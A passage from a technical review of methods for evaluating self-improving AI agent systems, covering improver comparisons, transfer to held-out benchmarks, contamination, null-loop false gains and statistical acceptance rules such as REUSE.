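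The common-data test takes less compute, because a run can consist of a single attempt, so researchers can repeat it many times. It also keeps one improver from gaining an advantage by happening to come across more revealing failures. However, it leaves out much of what an evolved improver may be good at. For example, one of the evolved hyperagents has a performance tracker that compares the average of the last five scores with the average of the five before, and returns nothing until it has ten scores. The tracker could not help in a one-attempt test with no history.

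The interactive test is the better default for a claim about self-improvement in general, since a real loop always lets the improver act on its own results. The common-data test is useful afterwards for finding out where an advantage comes from. Gathering evidence and using it are skills that interact, because an improver that reads logs well benefits more from choosing which logs to produce. The two tests therefore can't cleanly separate how much each skill contributes to the advantage.

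### Three experiments

#### STOP

The design is older than the current coding agents. Eric Zelikman and colleagues released STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in 2023. Its improver is a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of some code and keeps the best one. STOP applies this improver to the improver's own source code.

The STOP experiments ran the improver from each iteration on the same held-out tasks, starting from the same initial solutions. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the self-improved version helped with GPT-4 as the base model but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The base model rewrites the improver and then runs it, so a weak model can fail at either step.

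All three models are long out of date, so the failures of the weaker two don't show what current models can do. The result is still a good reason to report the base model with any improver gain, because the same self-improvement procedure can produce a gain with one model and none with another.

#### The two branches of MetaRSI

Tan and colleagues ran the clearest recent test, in the second term of the MetaRSI run. By then a separate agent had revised the improver's instructions once. They made two copies of the system the original improver had released at the end of the first term. The original improver worked on one copy and the revised improver on the other, with the same budget and sealed test sets.

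| Benchmark | Extra gain from the revised improver, in points |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1.7 |
| GPQA-D-hard100 | 2.6 |
| AIME | 3.3 |
| Average | 2.3 |

On average, the original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2, almost 50% more. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, filled every role in the loop, so the advantage did not come from a stronger model giving advice. The benchmarks that gained most under one improver also gained most under the other, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the revision changed the size of the improvement but not its direction.

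According to the paper's experimental setup, every reported number is a mean over five independent runs. The text gives no spread for the two averages, so the 2.3-point difference between them is hard to judge. On AIME, which has 60 problems, the extra gain is two problems. Luck on individual tasks alone could give the average difference a standard error of around one point, and variation in how the two loops unfold would add to this. The revised improver did better on all four benchmarks, which counts in its favour, but the four results come from the same runs, so they are not independent evidence.

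The choice of starting system may also have helped the revised improver. The original improver had just spent a full term on that system's predecessor and may have already made the best changes it could find. Running both improvers on the initial system, or on an unrelated one, would show whether the advantage holds more widely. The current experiment is good evidence that one revision made the improver modestly better, as measured from one starting system.

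#### The ignition test

The human-built agent AIDE-human proposed every change in the AIDE² run. Srikanth and colleagues argued that an evolved agent should take over this job only if it does it better. They called the comparison between evolved agents and AIDE-human an ignition test, because self-improvement would speed up only if the evolved agents were better at proposing changes.

The agent from step 47 of the run was the starting agent in both arms of the test. In one arm it was also the improver, working on a copy of its own code, and in the other the improver was AIDE-human. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps.

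Runs with the evolved improver ended at an average score of 0.780, and runs with AIDE-human at 0.782. The evolved improver came close to its final score after about 20 steps, and AIDE-human after about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the results inconclusive on both final score and speed, and say only that the evolved agent showed no obvious loss of ability as an improver.

The result is inconclusive because the test was too small to detect anything but a huge difference. Two sets of three runs can fall into 20 different rank orders. Even if every run with the evolved improver had beaten every run with AIDE-human, two equally good improvers would produce that result by chance one time in 20. The near-tie in the averages doesn't prove that the improvers are equally good either.

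The scores also come from the selection tasks, not from audits, and both improvers were trying to raise them. The final agents of the two arms could differ on outside benchmarks, as the agents from steps 47 and 85 did. Srikanth and colleagues wanted to run more seeds and audit every final agent, but found it too expensive. At the original run's pace, the six completed runs would take about 24 days if run one after another.

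AIDE-human is a strong improver built over two years, and it is not an earlier version of the evolved agent. The ignition test therefore addresses whether the evolved agent should replace the human-built improver. Testing whether the run's agents became better improvers would require comparing the agents from step 0 and step 47 on the same code. The evolved agent might well do better in that comparison, because the step 0 agent is much weaker than AIDE-human.

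### Letting the improver change or holding it fixed

More often, researchers run the whole loop twice from the same initial agent. In one run the improver can change, and in the other the original improver makes every modification. This *evolving-versus-frozen comparison* produced the following results in DGM and Hyperagents. The DGM figures are development scores, and the Hyperagents figures are median test scores over five runs, with 95% intervals.

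| Experiment | Initial agent | Frozen improver | Evolving improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| Hyperagents, paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) |
| Hyperagents, robot reward design | 0.060 | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |

The evolving improver did better every time, and both Hyperagents differences are statistically significant. On two of the three tasks, the frozen improver still achieved a large share of the gain, with 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and about half of the improvement in robot reward design.

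The paper-review result is the most dramatic but the least informative, because the initial agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. The frozen improver usually failed to fix this in 100 iterations.

That failure may have affected the robotics result as well. Each run worked on both tasks at once, and an agent that failed the preliminary check on either one did not get a full evaluation on either and received zeros for all the tasks it had not attempted. An agent that wrote good reward functions but badly formatted paper reviews would have looked worse than it was, and the search would have had less information to guide it. This probably happened more often with the frozen improver. Running the robotics task alone would give a cleaner comparison.

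Part of the difference in DGM was the number of usable agents. At the reported rates, the full system would have produced about 41 children that could still edit code over 80 rounds, and the control run about 26. More candidates make a high best score more likely.

#### What the comparison establishes

This experiment measures the total effect of letting the improver change over a run. That total is the right quantity for deciding whether to turn on self-modification, because it includes the attempts the system wastes on bad changes to its improver.

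Improvement@k does not establish that a later improver is better than an earlier one, even when both start with the same agent. After the first few modifications, they are working on different agents, and one improver may have made an early change that left its agents easier to improve.

The evolving run can also score higher than a run with a frozen improver even if no improver is better than the original. A frozen improver has the same prompt and tendencies throughout, so it may keep proposing similar changes. A run with many slightly different improvers will try a wider range of ideas, and the best result from a wider range tends to be higher. Each of those improvers, tested alone from a common start, might do no better than the original.

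The opposite error is possible too, when a ceiling set by the base model hides the advantage of a better improver.

A researcher who has completed an evolving run can add a same-start comparison with a moderate amount of extra compute. The archive already contains the original improver and the one from the last round. The researcher then runs each a few times from the same starting agents, with perhaps 20 attempts per run. Tan and colleagues' five-term experiment includes both designs, with a same-start comparison in the second term and an evolving-versus-frozen comparison from the third term on.

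### What a claim of compounding would need

To show compounding, a researcher has to measure several successive improver gains and find that they grow. Chen and colleagues also require a stated horizon, the total cost, and a clear definition of the quantity said to be growing. The definition matters because an improver's advantage per run could rise while its advantage per dollar falls.

Pausing the loop every few rounds to compare the current improver with the previous one on the latest agent gives a sound result each time. However, these results can't be used on their own to tell whether the gains between improvers are growing or shrinking, because the starting agent also changes from one comparison to the next. Suppose the first comparison finds an improver gain of 4 points and the second, on a later agent, finds 2. The improvers may be gaining less each time, or the later agent may have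 fewer faults left for any improver to fix.

The solution is to have the original improver and those from rounds 5, 10 and 15 each work on every agent in one fixed starting set, with the same budget. The starting agents need to score low enough that the last improver does not bring them to the maximum score. If it does, the researcher can instead measure how many attempts each improver needs to reach a given score.

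Such a series needs far more runs than a single comparison. The change from one improver gain to the next depends on the results of three improvers, so its standard error is about 2.4 times that of each average result, as with three audits of a chain. If individual runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, reducing that standard error to 1 point requires 54 runs for each improver, or 162 in total. The ignition test had six runs. Using the same starting agents throughout reduces the number needed, but probably not to just a few.

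A few studies have run several successive improvers from the same start. STOP measured the improver from each iteration this way. Chen and colleagues also list *RSIFlow*, which covers rounds 0 to 4, and a 2025 study by Yoichi Ishibashi and colleagues, which covers iterations 1 to 3. Neither study states that the budgets were equal.

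## Checking that gains carry over to unseen tasks

All of these designs end with an audit on held-out tasks, and its value depends on how much those tasks differ from the ones the loop worked on. An agent that has spent 80 rounds on Polyglot exercises may have become a better programmer in general, better only at Polyglot exercises, or better only at the 50 exercises the loop used.

### Degrees of separation

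The table lists the ways in which a test can differ from the development tasks, roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

| What the test changes | What a gain rules out | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Private data for the same task | The agent only fitted its answer to the feedback it could see | Tricks for that task, or luck in selection |
| New tasks from the same benchmark | The harness only contains answers or tricks for particular tasks | Habits that suit the benchmark's format, projects or grader |
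| Another benchmark | The gain depends on what is peculiar to the first benchmark | Features that both benchmarks share, such as unit tests |
| Another programming language | The harness only contains rules for one language | Habits that suit coding tasks in general |
| Another base model | The harness only makes up for one model's weaknesses | Tricks for particular tasks, if the tasks are old |
| Another domain | The gain is confined to coding | Similarities between the two domains |

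SWE-bench's hidden tests provide the smallest separation between what the agent sees and what it is scored on. Passing them rules out a patch that works only on the examples in the issue, but it is weak evidence that the agent will solve the next issue. A self-improvement loop can also remove this separation, as DGM does by including the tests in its diagnosis prompt.

Changing the base model is separate from the other changes. A researcher can do it with the old tasks or with new ones, and the two experiments test different things.

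### The agent or the improver

To test whether the evolved agent carries over, a researcher freezes it and runs it on the new tasks. To test the improver, the researcher gives it an agent in the new setting and measures how much it can improve on that agent. One can carry over without the other. When the evolved hyperagents were moved to mathematics grading, their task agents scored 0.0, but their improvers built agents that reached 0.63.

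The experiments below all test the product, so they are not evidence of improver gain.

### From new tasks to a new benchmark

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one evolved agent on further tasks from its own benchmark and on other benchmarks. The paper's system, MGM, extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine with two new ways to diagnose faults. One compares an agent's logs from two tasks, and the other compares two agents' logs from the same task. Both systems started from the same agent, used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had 200 task evaluations on 60 Polyglot tasks.

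The final MGM agent then attempted all 225 Polyglot tasks and solved 210, or 93.3%. The 225 tasks include the 60 evolution tasks, so this isn't a clean held-out score. But even if the agent solved all 60, it must have solved at least 150 of the other 165, or 91%. Nearly all of the gain therefore carried over to the rest of the benchmark, unless the 60 tasks were unusually hard for the initial agent, which solved about half of them.

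Much less of the gain carried over to other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues froze the agents that had evolved on Polyglot and ran them on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages.

| Tasks | Initial agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, 60 evolution tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
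| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 27.1 points on its development tasks and essentially nothing elsewhere. Its 3.4-point loss on SWE-bench Pro is only two tasks, so it is better described as no transfer than as harm. MGM's gains of 10.0 and 13.3 points amount to six and eight tasks. Each gain is about 1.4 standard errors above zero, and their average is about two, so some transfer is likely, but its size is very uncertain. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they had the resources for only a few independent runs.

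A harness can also pass a test on new tasks from its own benchmark but fail on other benchmarks. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) evolved a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. They tested it on 40 more Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of office work: JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents.

The method, also called RRSI, limits how many edits one proposal can combine, uses a critic model to reject edits that are specific to the benchmark, and accepts a change that uses more tokens only if it raises the score. The table compares RRSI with an unrestrained version of the same search ("unregularised") and with two earlier methods, Meta-Harness and TTHE.

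| Harness | Development tasks | New Harvey LAB tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| Unregularised | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Every evolved harness gained about two points on new Harvey LAB tasks, so those results alone could not show which method was better or whether any had overfitted. On the other benchmarks, the results differed more. The unregularised search gained only 0.6 points, despite having the highest development score in the ablation, 92.8, and TTHE fell below the initial harness. RRSI gained 3.9 points, although it had the lowest development score of any evolved harness.

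The gains on new Harvey LAB tasks are still real. A law firm whose work resembles Harvey LAB might reasonably be satisfied with any of these harnesses, although the unregularised one used 3.80 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the initial one. The results in the last column are needed to support a claim that the agent has become better at office work in general.

RRSI's gains transferred less in coding. A harness that gained 6.0 points on its development benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, gained 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the initial harness already scored 82.0%.

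Transfer between two benchmarks can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Zhang and colleagues ran DGM's best SWE-bench agent on Polyglot, where it scored 28.9%. The initial agent scored 14.2% and the agent that had evolved on Polyglot scored 30.7%, so evolving on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score almost as much as evolving on Polyglot did. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent and 50.0% for the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench.

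This asymmetry makes some sense because SWE-bench agents have to navigate large projects and may need to edit several files, while a Polyglot task mostly involves writing one file. An agent that has learned to handle large projects probably has most of the skills it needs for single files. A paper that reports transfer in only one direction may therefore be reporting the easier one, even if unintentionally.

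### Another language or base model

To test whether gains carry over to other programming languages, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of DGM on only Polyglot's Python tasks, then tested the resulting agent on the other five languages. It did a little worse on them than an agent evolved on all six, but much better than the initial agent and Aider, a widely used human-designed coding agent. Most of the agent's improvements were evidently not specific to Python.

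The results for base models are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues kept each evolved harness and replaced the model that solves the tasks.

| Where the harness evolved | Model in the test | Initial harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
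| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench harness helped all three models. The Polyglot harness more than doubled o3-mini's score but solved only about three more tasks out of 225 with either Claude model. The Polyglot results suggest that the improvements don't generalize across models, although Zhang and colleagues interpret both sets of results as evidence that they do. Both Claude models scored higher with the initial harness than o3-mini did with the evolved one, so the evolution may mainly have corrected weaknesses that only o3-mini had.

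These tests also take their SWE-bench scores from the same 200 tasks on which the loop had measured its best agents. Zhang and colleagues cite their transfer results as evidence that DGM did not hard-code answers to the hidden tests. Transfer to other benchmarks supports this, but transfer to other models on the same tasks doesn't, because a harness with hard-coded answers would supply them to any model.

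Liu and colleagues likewise changed the model but not the tasks. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks used to evolve it, the MGM harness gained 10.0 points with Qwen, 16.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 30.0 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The gains with DeepSeek may be larger partly because those models ran without their thinking mode, while Qwen ran with it. A harness that adds planning and checking helps more when the model does less of either on its own.

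DGM's transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot is the stronger test because it apparently changed both the tasks and the model. The harness had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the initial agent's 14.2% on Polyglot is its score with o3-mini.

Xia and colleagues repeated their whole search with a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and gained 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. This shows that their method works with more than one model, but it doesn't test whether a finished harness carries over to another model, because each model got its own. To test that, they gave the harness from the Gemini 3.5 Flash search to the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which then solved 13 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 10.

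### Harder tasks and other kinds of task

*SelfImprove-Bench*, from November 2026, orders its tests by how far they are from the tasks a system practised on. It uses six games, two each for planning, reasoning and exploration. In Farm, for example, the agent plans which crops to buy and sell, and Sweepmine is a version of Minesweeper. The paper tests three systems: ACE, which keeps a playbook of advice for the agent; AHE, which also rewrites its tools and code; and Hyperagents. Each system practised on one game at a time, giving 18 combinations of system and game.

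| Test after practice | Combinations in which the score rose |
|---|---|
| New instances of the same game | 16 of 18 |
| Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| The other game of the same kind | 9 of 18 |
| Games of a different kind (Hyperagents system only) | 5 of 8 |

Gains were less reliable when the test tasks were less like the practice tasks. On the other game of the same kind, seven scores fell and two did not change, so practice failed to help about as often as it helped. All three systems got better at Sweepmine after practising on Hero, a text adventure with hidden rules, but slightly worse at Hero after practising on Sweepmine.

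The individual results are noisy. Two of the games had only five fixed test tasks each, so a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 on either could come from a single task. The games are also very different from software work, so the counts are more a warning that coding agents' gains may not transfer than an estimate of how often they will.

Like the coding studies, the ladder compares a final agent with an initial one, so it tests the agent produced, not the improver itself. The main runs produced no changed improver to test, because none of the 915 changes that the three systems retained affected one. A variant that explicitly allows changes to the improver scored 1.33 on new instances of the card game Combat, compared with 1.21 when the improver was held fixed. Both scores come from the same game, so they don't show whether the evolved improver would be any better at improving agents for another game.

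### Why a held-out test can be weaker than it looks

Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of recursive self-improvement and found that 90% tested the final system on something beyond the development tasks, counting studies where the separation was partial or unclear. Only 60% tested it on tasks that had played no part in any selection.

Test information probably leaks most often when researchers use test scores to choose which agent to report. Suppose an agent's score on 60 test tasks varies between repeated evaluations with a standard deviation of 4 points. If a researcher tests ten equally good agents from a self-improvement run and reports the best score, that score will be about 6 points too high on average. Choosing settings by test score, or revising the method after a disappointing result, also inflates the reported score.

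Liu and colleagues avoided this on Polyglot by choosing the final agent from the search results. They chose one that had solved 91% of 35 tasks over two with perfect scores, one on 15 tasks and the other on 4, because those scores were more likely to be due to luck.

#### Tasks the base model has already seen

Held-out tasks are kept out of the self-improvement loop, but they may be in the base model's training data, a problem known as *contamination*. Zhang and colleagues consider this likely for SWE-bench, whose issues and fixes are public, and less likely for Polyglot. Liu and colleagues warn that their public benchmarks may also overlap with training data.

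Comparing two harnesses around the same model only partly controls for contamination, because one harness may help the model recall memorised fixes more often. An agent that reads more of the surrounding code, or makes three attempts instead of one, gives the model more chances to recognise an issue and reproduce the known patch. Such a gain would shrink on code the model had never seen. Contamination can also hide a real gain if the initial agent already solves many tasks from memory.

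The best remedy is to use tasks that were written after the model's training cutoff or never made public. Generating new tasks on demand also works where possible, as in four of the games in *SelfImprove-Bench*.

#### Tasks with too much in common

SWE-bench draws its tasks from 12 Python projects, so a random split will usually put tasks from the same project in both the development and test sets. An agent that has noted how to run one project's test suite will then do better on "unseen" tasks from that project, but the note won't help with other projects.

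Different benchmarks can share tasks. Xia and colleagues evolved another harness on EngDesign, a set of engineering problems, and tested it on Frontier-Eng, but they had to exclude the EngDesign tasks that Frontier-Eng reuses. Automatic checks can also miss duplicates. The one in *SelfImprove-Bench* compares task descriptions that include a random seed, so it would miss two seeds that produce the same game.

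Unseen tasks may still be scored in the same way as the original ones. One habit that spread through the MGM archive was reading the tests and existing code for exact function names, expected values and error messages before writing anything. This is good practice wherever unit tests decide the score, as they do on Polyglot and all the SWE-bench variants. MGM's transfer results therefore can't show whether its agent would also do better when a person judges the code.

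The test tasks may also resemble each other. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT choose the 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and 15 of them come from a single project, the email program Tutanota. A harness that suits that project would gain several points. Choosing tasks at random, with a limit per project, would have been better, but the paper lists every task, so readers can see the imbalance.

### Building the split before the run

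It is much easier to separate the tasks before a run than to prove afterwards that they were separate. The following steps cover the problems above:

1. Write down what the experiment is supposed to show. A claim about fixing bugs in Python projects needs new projects, and a claim about coding in general needs other benchmarks and languages. Chen and colleagues call it a *scope gap* when a claim is broader than its tests.
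2. Group the tasks by project, and assign whole projects at random with a recorded seed. With 20 projects, 12 could go to development, 3 to choosing the final agent and 5 to the audit.
3. Keep the development tasks varied. When the Hyperagents system practised on one fixed instance of Combat, it scored 0.77 on new instances, compared with 1.43 after practice on random ones.
4. Add at least one outside benchmark with a different format and, if possible, a different kind of grader. Include some tasks that are newer than the base model's training data.
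5. Search for duplicates between the development tasks and every audit set.
6. Check that the audit sets are large enough. With 60 tasks, each task is worth 1.7 points, so a real gain of 3 points would be invisible. If a benchmark is too small to divide, use all of it for development and audit on another, as Xia and colleagues did with the 61 tasks of EngDesign.
7. Store the audit tasks, their tests and all logs from them where neither the agents nor the improver can read them.
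8. Fix the settings and the rule for choosing the final agent.
9. After the run, score the initial and final agents on every audit set over the same period. If the results lead to a change in the method, treat those tasks as development tasks from then on and find new ones for the next audit.

An improver has to practise in a new setting before anyone can audit the agents it produces there, so a set of unseen tasks is not enough to test it. The researcher should reserve a whole benchmark or domain that neither improver has worked on. The test also needs a starting agent and separate tasks for practice, for choosing the final agent and for the audit.

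## Ruling out chance and extra computing

Even when an experiment keeps its tasks well separated, a score can rise simply because the search picked an agent that scored well by chance, or because later agents used more computing than earlier ones.

### A loop in which nothing improves

Chen and colleagues calculate how much apparent progress luck alone produces. In their *null loop*, a starting agent and N edited versions of it each get a score on a fixed development set, and a new version replaces the incumbent whenever its score is higher. No edit changes the true success rate, so the scores differ only by independent random errors.

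The loop still accepts changes. Count the starting agent as the first one scored. The i-th agent replaces the incumbent only if its score is the highest so far, and since all i scores come from the same distribution, the chance of that is 1/i. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{N+1}$$

which is 4.2 for N = 99. The size of the errors doesn't matter. A loop with very precise scores accepts just as many useless changes, but each one appears to add less.

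The errors determine the size of the reported gain. The final incumbent has the highest of N + 1 scores. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is therefore σ times the expected maximum of N + 1 standard normal draws, which is 2.51 for 100 draws.

Suppose the development set has 60 tasks and every version solves each task with probability 0.30. The standard deviation of a score is $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/60}=0.059$, so after 99 useless proposals, the best score will on average be 2.51 × 0.059 = 0.148 above the true rate, an apparent rise from 30% to about 45%. The next table gives the false gains, in percentage points, for other sizes.

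| Useless proposals | Expected acceptances | False gain, 60 tasks | False gain, 200 tasks | False gain, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 14.8 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 19.2 | 10.5 | 6.6 |

Adding tasks reduces the false gain more than cutting proposals does. Cutting proposals from 1,000 to 25 removes about 40% of the false gain, while raising the number of tasks from 60 to 500 removes about two thirds.

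These figures are probably too high for most coding benchmarks, because tasks differ in difficulty. If the agents always solve 12 of the 60 tasks, never solve 36 and have an even chance on the other 12, the average is still 30%. But only those last 12 tasks contribute randomness, so the standard deviation falls to 0.029 and the false gain to 7 points. Chen and colleagues call their result a reference point rather than a bound for this kind of reason. Errors on shared tasks are correlated, and with perfectly correlated errors the loop would accept nothing. The loop also accepts fewer changes if it requires a minimum margin, or if the benchmark is small and many scores tie.

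#### Seven, two and four acceptances

The AIDE² run accepted seven of 99 proposals, and two further runs accepted two and four. The average is 4.3, almost exactly what a null loop of that length would produce. A null loop accepts seven or more changes about 11% of the time and two or fewer about 19% of the time, so none of the three counts is unusual. (Some of AIDE²'s proposals crashed and got no grade, but this makes little difference. With 80 graded proposals the expected count would be 4.0.)

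The fact that all three runs accepted at least one proposal doesn't help rule out chance either. A null loop with 99 proposals would do the same in 99 runs out of 100, because it accepts nothing only if the starting agent happens to get the highest of the 100 scores.

The shape of a null loop's curve also looks like research progress. Half of the expected acceptances come in the first 11 proposals, and then they thin out, as they would in a real search that had used up its easy ideas. Two of AIDE²'s seven acceptances came that early, which matches the null loop. The other five came later, compared with about two expected from a null loop, which is weak evidence for real improvement.

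The size of the rise is a little more informative. The incumbent's grade rose by 0.075. Luck alone would produce a rise that large on average only if a single grade had a standard deviation of 0.03. If the standard deviation were 0.01, luck would produce an average rise of 0.025, a third of the observed rise.

The outside benchmarks give much better evidence because the loop never used them to choose anything. A null loop's expected gain on them is therefore zero, however many proposals it tried. On ALE-Bench the final agent beat the starting agent by 254 points, about seven standard errors. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench the difference was about 3.5 standard errors. Chance doesn't plausibly explain these gains, though it could explain the number of acceptances. But Srikanth and colleagues audited agents from only one of the three runs, so this strong evidence that the agent improved in that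 run is only weak evidence that the procedure generally produces better agents.

#### Improvement@k as a plain maximum

The formula for imp@k has the same flaw because it takes the highest test score among k new agents. Suppose an improver makes 50 edits that neither help nor hurt an agent that solves 30% of 100 test tasks. Each score has a standard deviation of 0.046, and the highest of 50 scores is expected to be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the formula gives an imp@50 of about 0.10. If the evaluator instead picks the agent using separate validation tasks and then scores it on the test tasks, the expected imp@50 is zero.

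Comparing two improvers doesn't reliably cancel the error. If only 20 of the 50 agents edited by one improver run, while 45 of the other's do, the second has more chances to get a high score by luck. It will appear 1.6 points better even though neither has improved anything. An improver that makes bolder edits also gains an advantage, because more varied scores tend to have a higher maximum.

The published imp@50 of 0.63 on mathematics grading does not have this problem. Zhang and colleagues selected on validation scores, and an agent whose answers are all in the wrong format always scores zero, so there was hardly any noise to select from.

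### Estimating the false gain

The simplest remedy is to score the final agent on fresh tasks. This removes the bias from the reported gain if errors in the new scores are unrelated to the selection, but the loop can still accept bad changes along the way. Srikanth and colleagues point out that a falsely accepted rewrite becomes the new incumbent, so one noisy comparison can derail the rest of a run.

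A *null control* measures the false gain directly. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds, one that runs the loop with proposals that cannot help and one that runs it with shuffled feedback. For a coding agent, a proposal that cannot help could be a renamed variable or a new comment. A full control needs as many evaluations as the real run, but there is a cheaper version:

1. Score the unchanged starting agent about 20 times on the development tasks.
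2. Calculate the standard deviation of those scores.
3. Multiply it by the expected maximum for the number of agents in the real run.

On the 60 Polyglot tasks, this would take about 18 million tokens, at the 0.89 million per evaluation that Zhang and colleagues estimate. It accounts for randomness between repeated attempts, but not for luck in which tasks were chosen. Two harnesses that are equally good across all possible tasks can still differ on these 60, and a search will favour the one that happens to do better on them.

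Shuffled feedback is more useful for testing how much selection contributes. Attaching each proposal's score to some other proposal makes selection random. If the audited score still rises as much as in the real run, the proposals must be good and selection must be contributing little.

Repeating the whole run is the best check on luck during the search, but only if the researcher audits the final agent each time. Chen and colleagues found that 22% of the 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement audited two or more reruns.

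### Promotion rules with error guarantees

A loop can also require stronger evidence before it accepts a change. An ordinary significance test for each proposal is not enough. If all 99 proposals are useless and the loop tests each one on fresh tasks at the 5% level, it will still accept about five.

#### Fresh tasks for every test

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the error over the whole run. The loop may screen proposals however it likes. Once it has chosen one, it freezes the code and compares it with the incumbent on freshly sampled tasks. The k-th such test has its own error limit, for example

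$$\alpha_k=\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

The limits are 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on. They add up to 0.05 even if the run never ends, so the probability of *ever* accepting a change that doesn't help is at most 5%. Failed and interrupted tests both count towards k, since otherwise the loop could restart a test until it passed.

To show what happens without confirmation, Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs on a numerical problem where they knew the true quality of every configuration. Each run proposed 40 changes and screened each one on eight sampled tasks. When screening was the only test, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement.

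The price is the number of tasks. For one simple test that works with any bounded score, a real gain of μ passes with probability at least 1 − β if the number of fresh tasks exceeds

$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

This formula requires about 8,100 tasks for an 80% chance of confirming a 5-point gain on the first test. The formula is cautious, and a paired test needs around 600 tasks when the two agents' results differ on only a fifth of them. That is still more tasks than SWE-bench Verified contains, and the next proposal needs another fresh sample.

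The loop may draw these samples at random, with replacement, from one fixed pool. The guarantee then covers only performance on that pool.

#### Reusing the same tasks

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule called REUSE that keeps one evaluation set for the whole run. Reusing an evaluation set normally invalidates a statistical test, because the improver has learned from earlier results on the same tasks and its new proposals may fit their peculiarities. REUSE limits this learning by showing the improver only which candidate, if any, the loop accepted based on the evaluation set. The improver still gets the logs and scores of separate development tasks.

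The rule compares the candidate with the incumbent on each evaluation task and excludes tasks where both succeed or both fail. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent should win at most half of the M remaining tasks. The p-value is the probability that M tosses of a fair coin give at least as many heads as the candidate has wins.

The candidate must beat a threshold that allows for every way the run could have gone. If the loop has accepted m changes in the t − 1 rounds so far, and each round offers K candidates, there are $\binom{t-1}{m}K^m$ possible sequences of decisions. The improver can depend on the evaluation set only through that sequence, so the rule treats each one as a separate set of tests and divides the error limit among them:

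$$\delta_{t,m}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(m+1)(m+2)\,\binom{t-1}{m}K^{m+1}}$$

The probability of accepting even one change that doesn't help over the whole run is at most α. The loop also uses part of each δ to compute a lower bound on the gain, and the sum of these bounds is a certified minimum for the total improvement.

The threshold shrinks very fast. With α = 0.05, one candidate per round and half of δ assigned to the coin-toss test, a candidate in the first round needs a p-value of at most 0.00625. On 60 tasks, it would pass by winning eight and losing none. In round 50, after three acceptances, the threshold is about 3 in 100 billion, and the candidate would need to win 36 tasks and lose none.

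Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest gain that the rule can reliably detect. The table applies the formula to two agents whose results differ on 20% of tasks.

| Evaluation tasks | First round | Round 50, after three acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.4 points | 14.0 points |
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 7.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |

REUSE was tested on predicting forest cover from a table of measurements, a problem with plenty of easily obtained data. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a prediction program in each of 200 rounds. Each rule was tested in 30 runs. An acceptance counted as false if the new program was no better on 50,000 examples that the search never used. These are some of the results with 2,000 evaluation examples.

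| Rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances, all 30 runs | Final true gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Population search | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Parent selection as in DGM | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% split evenly over all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

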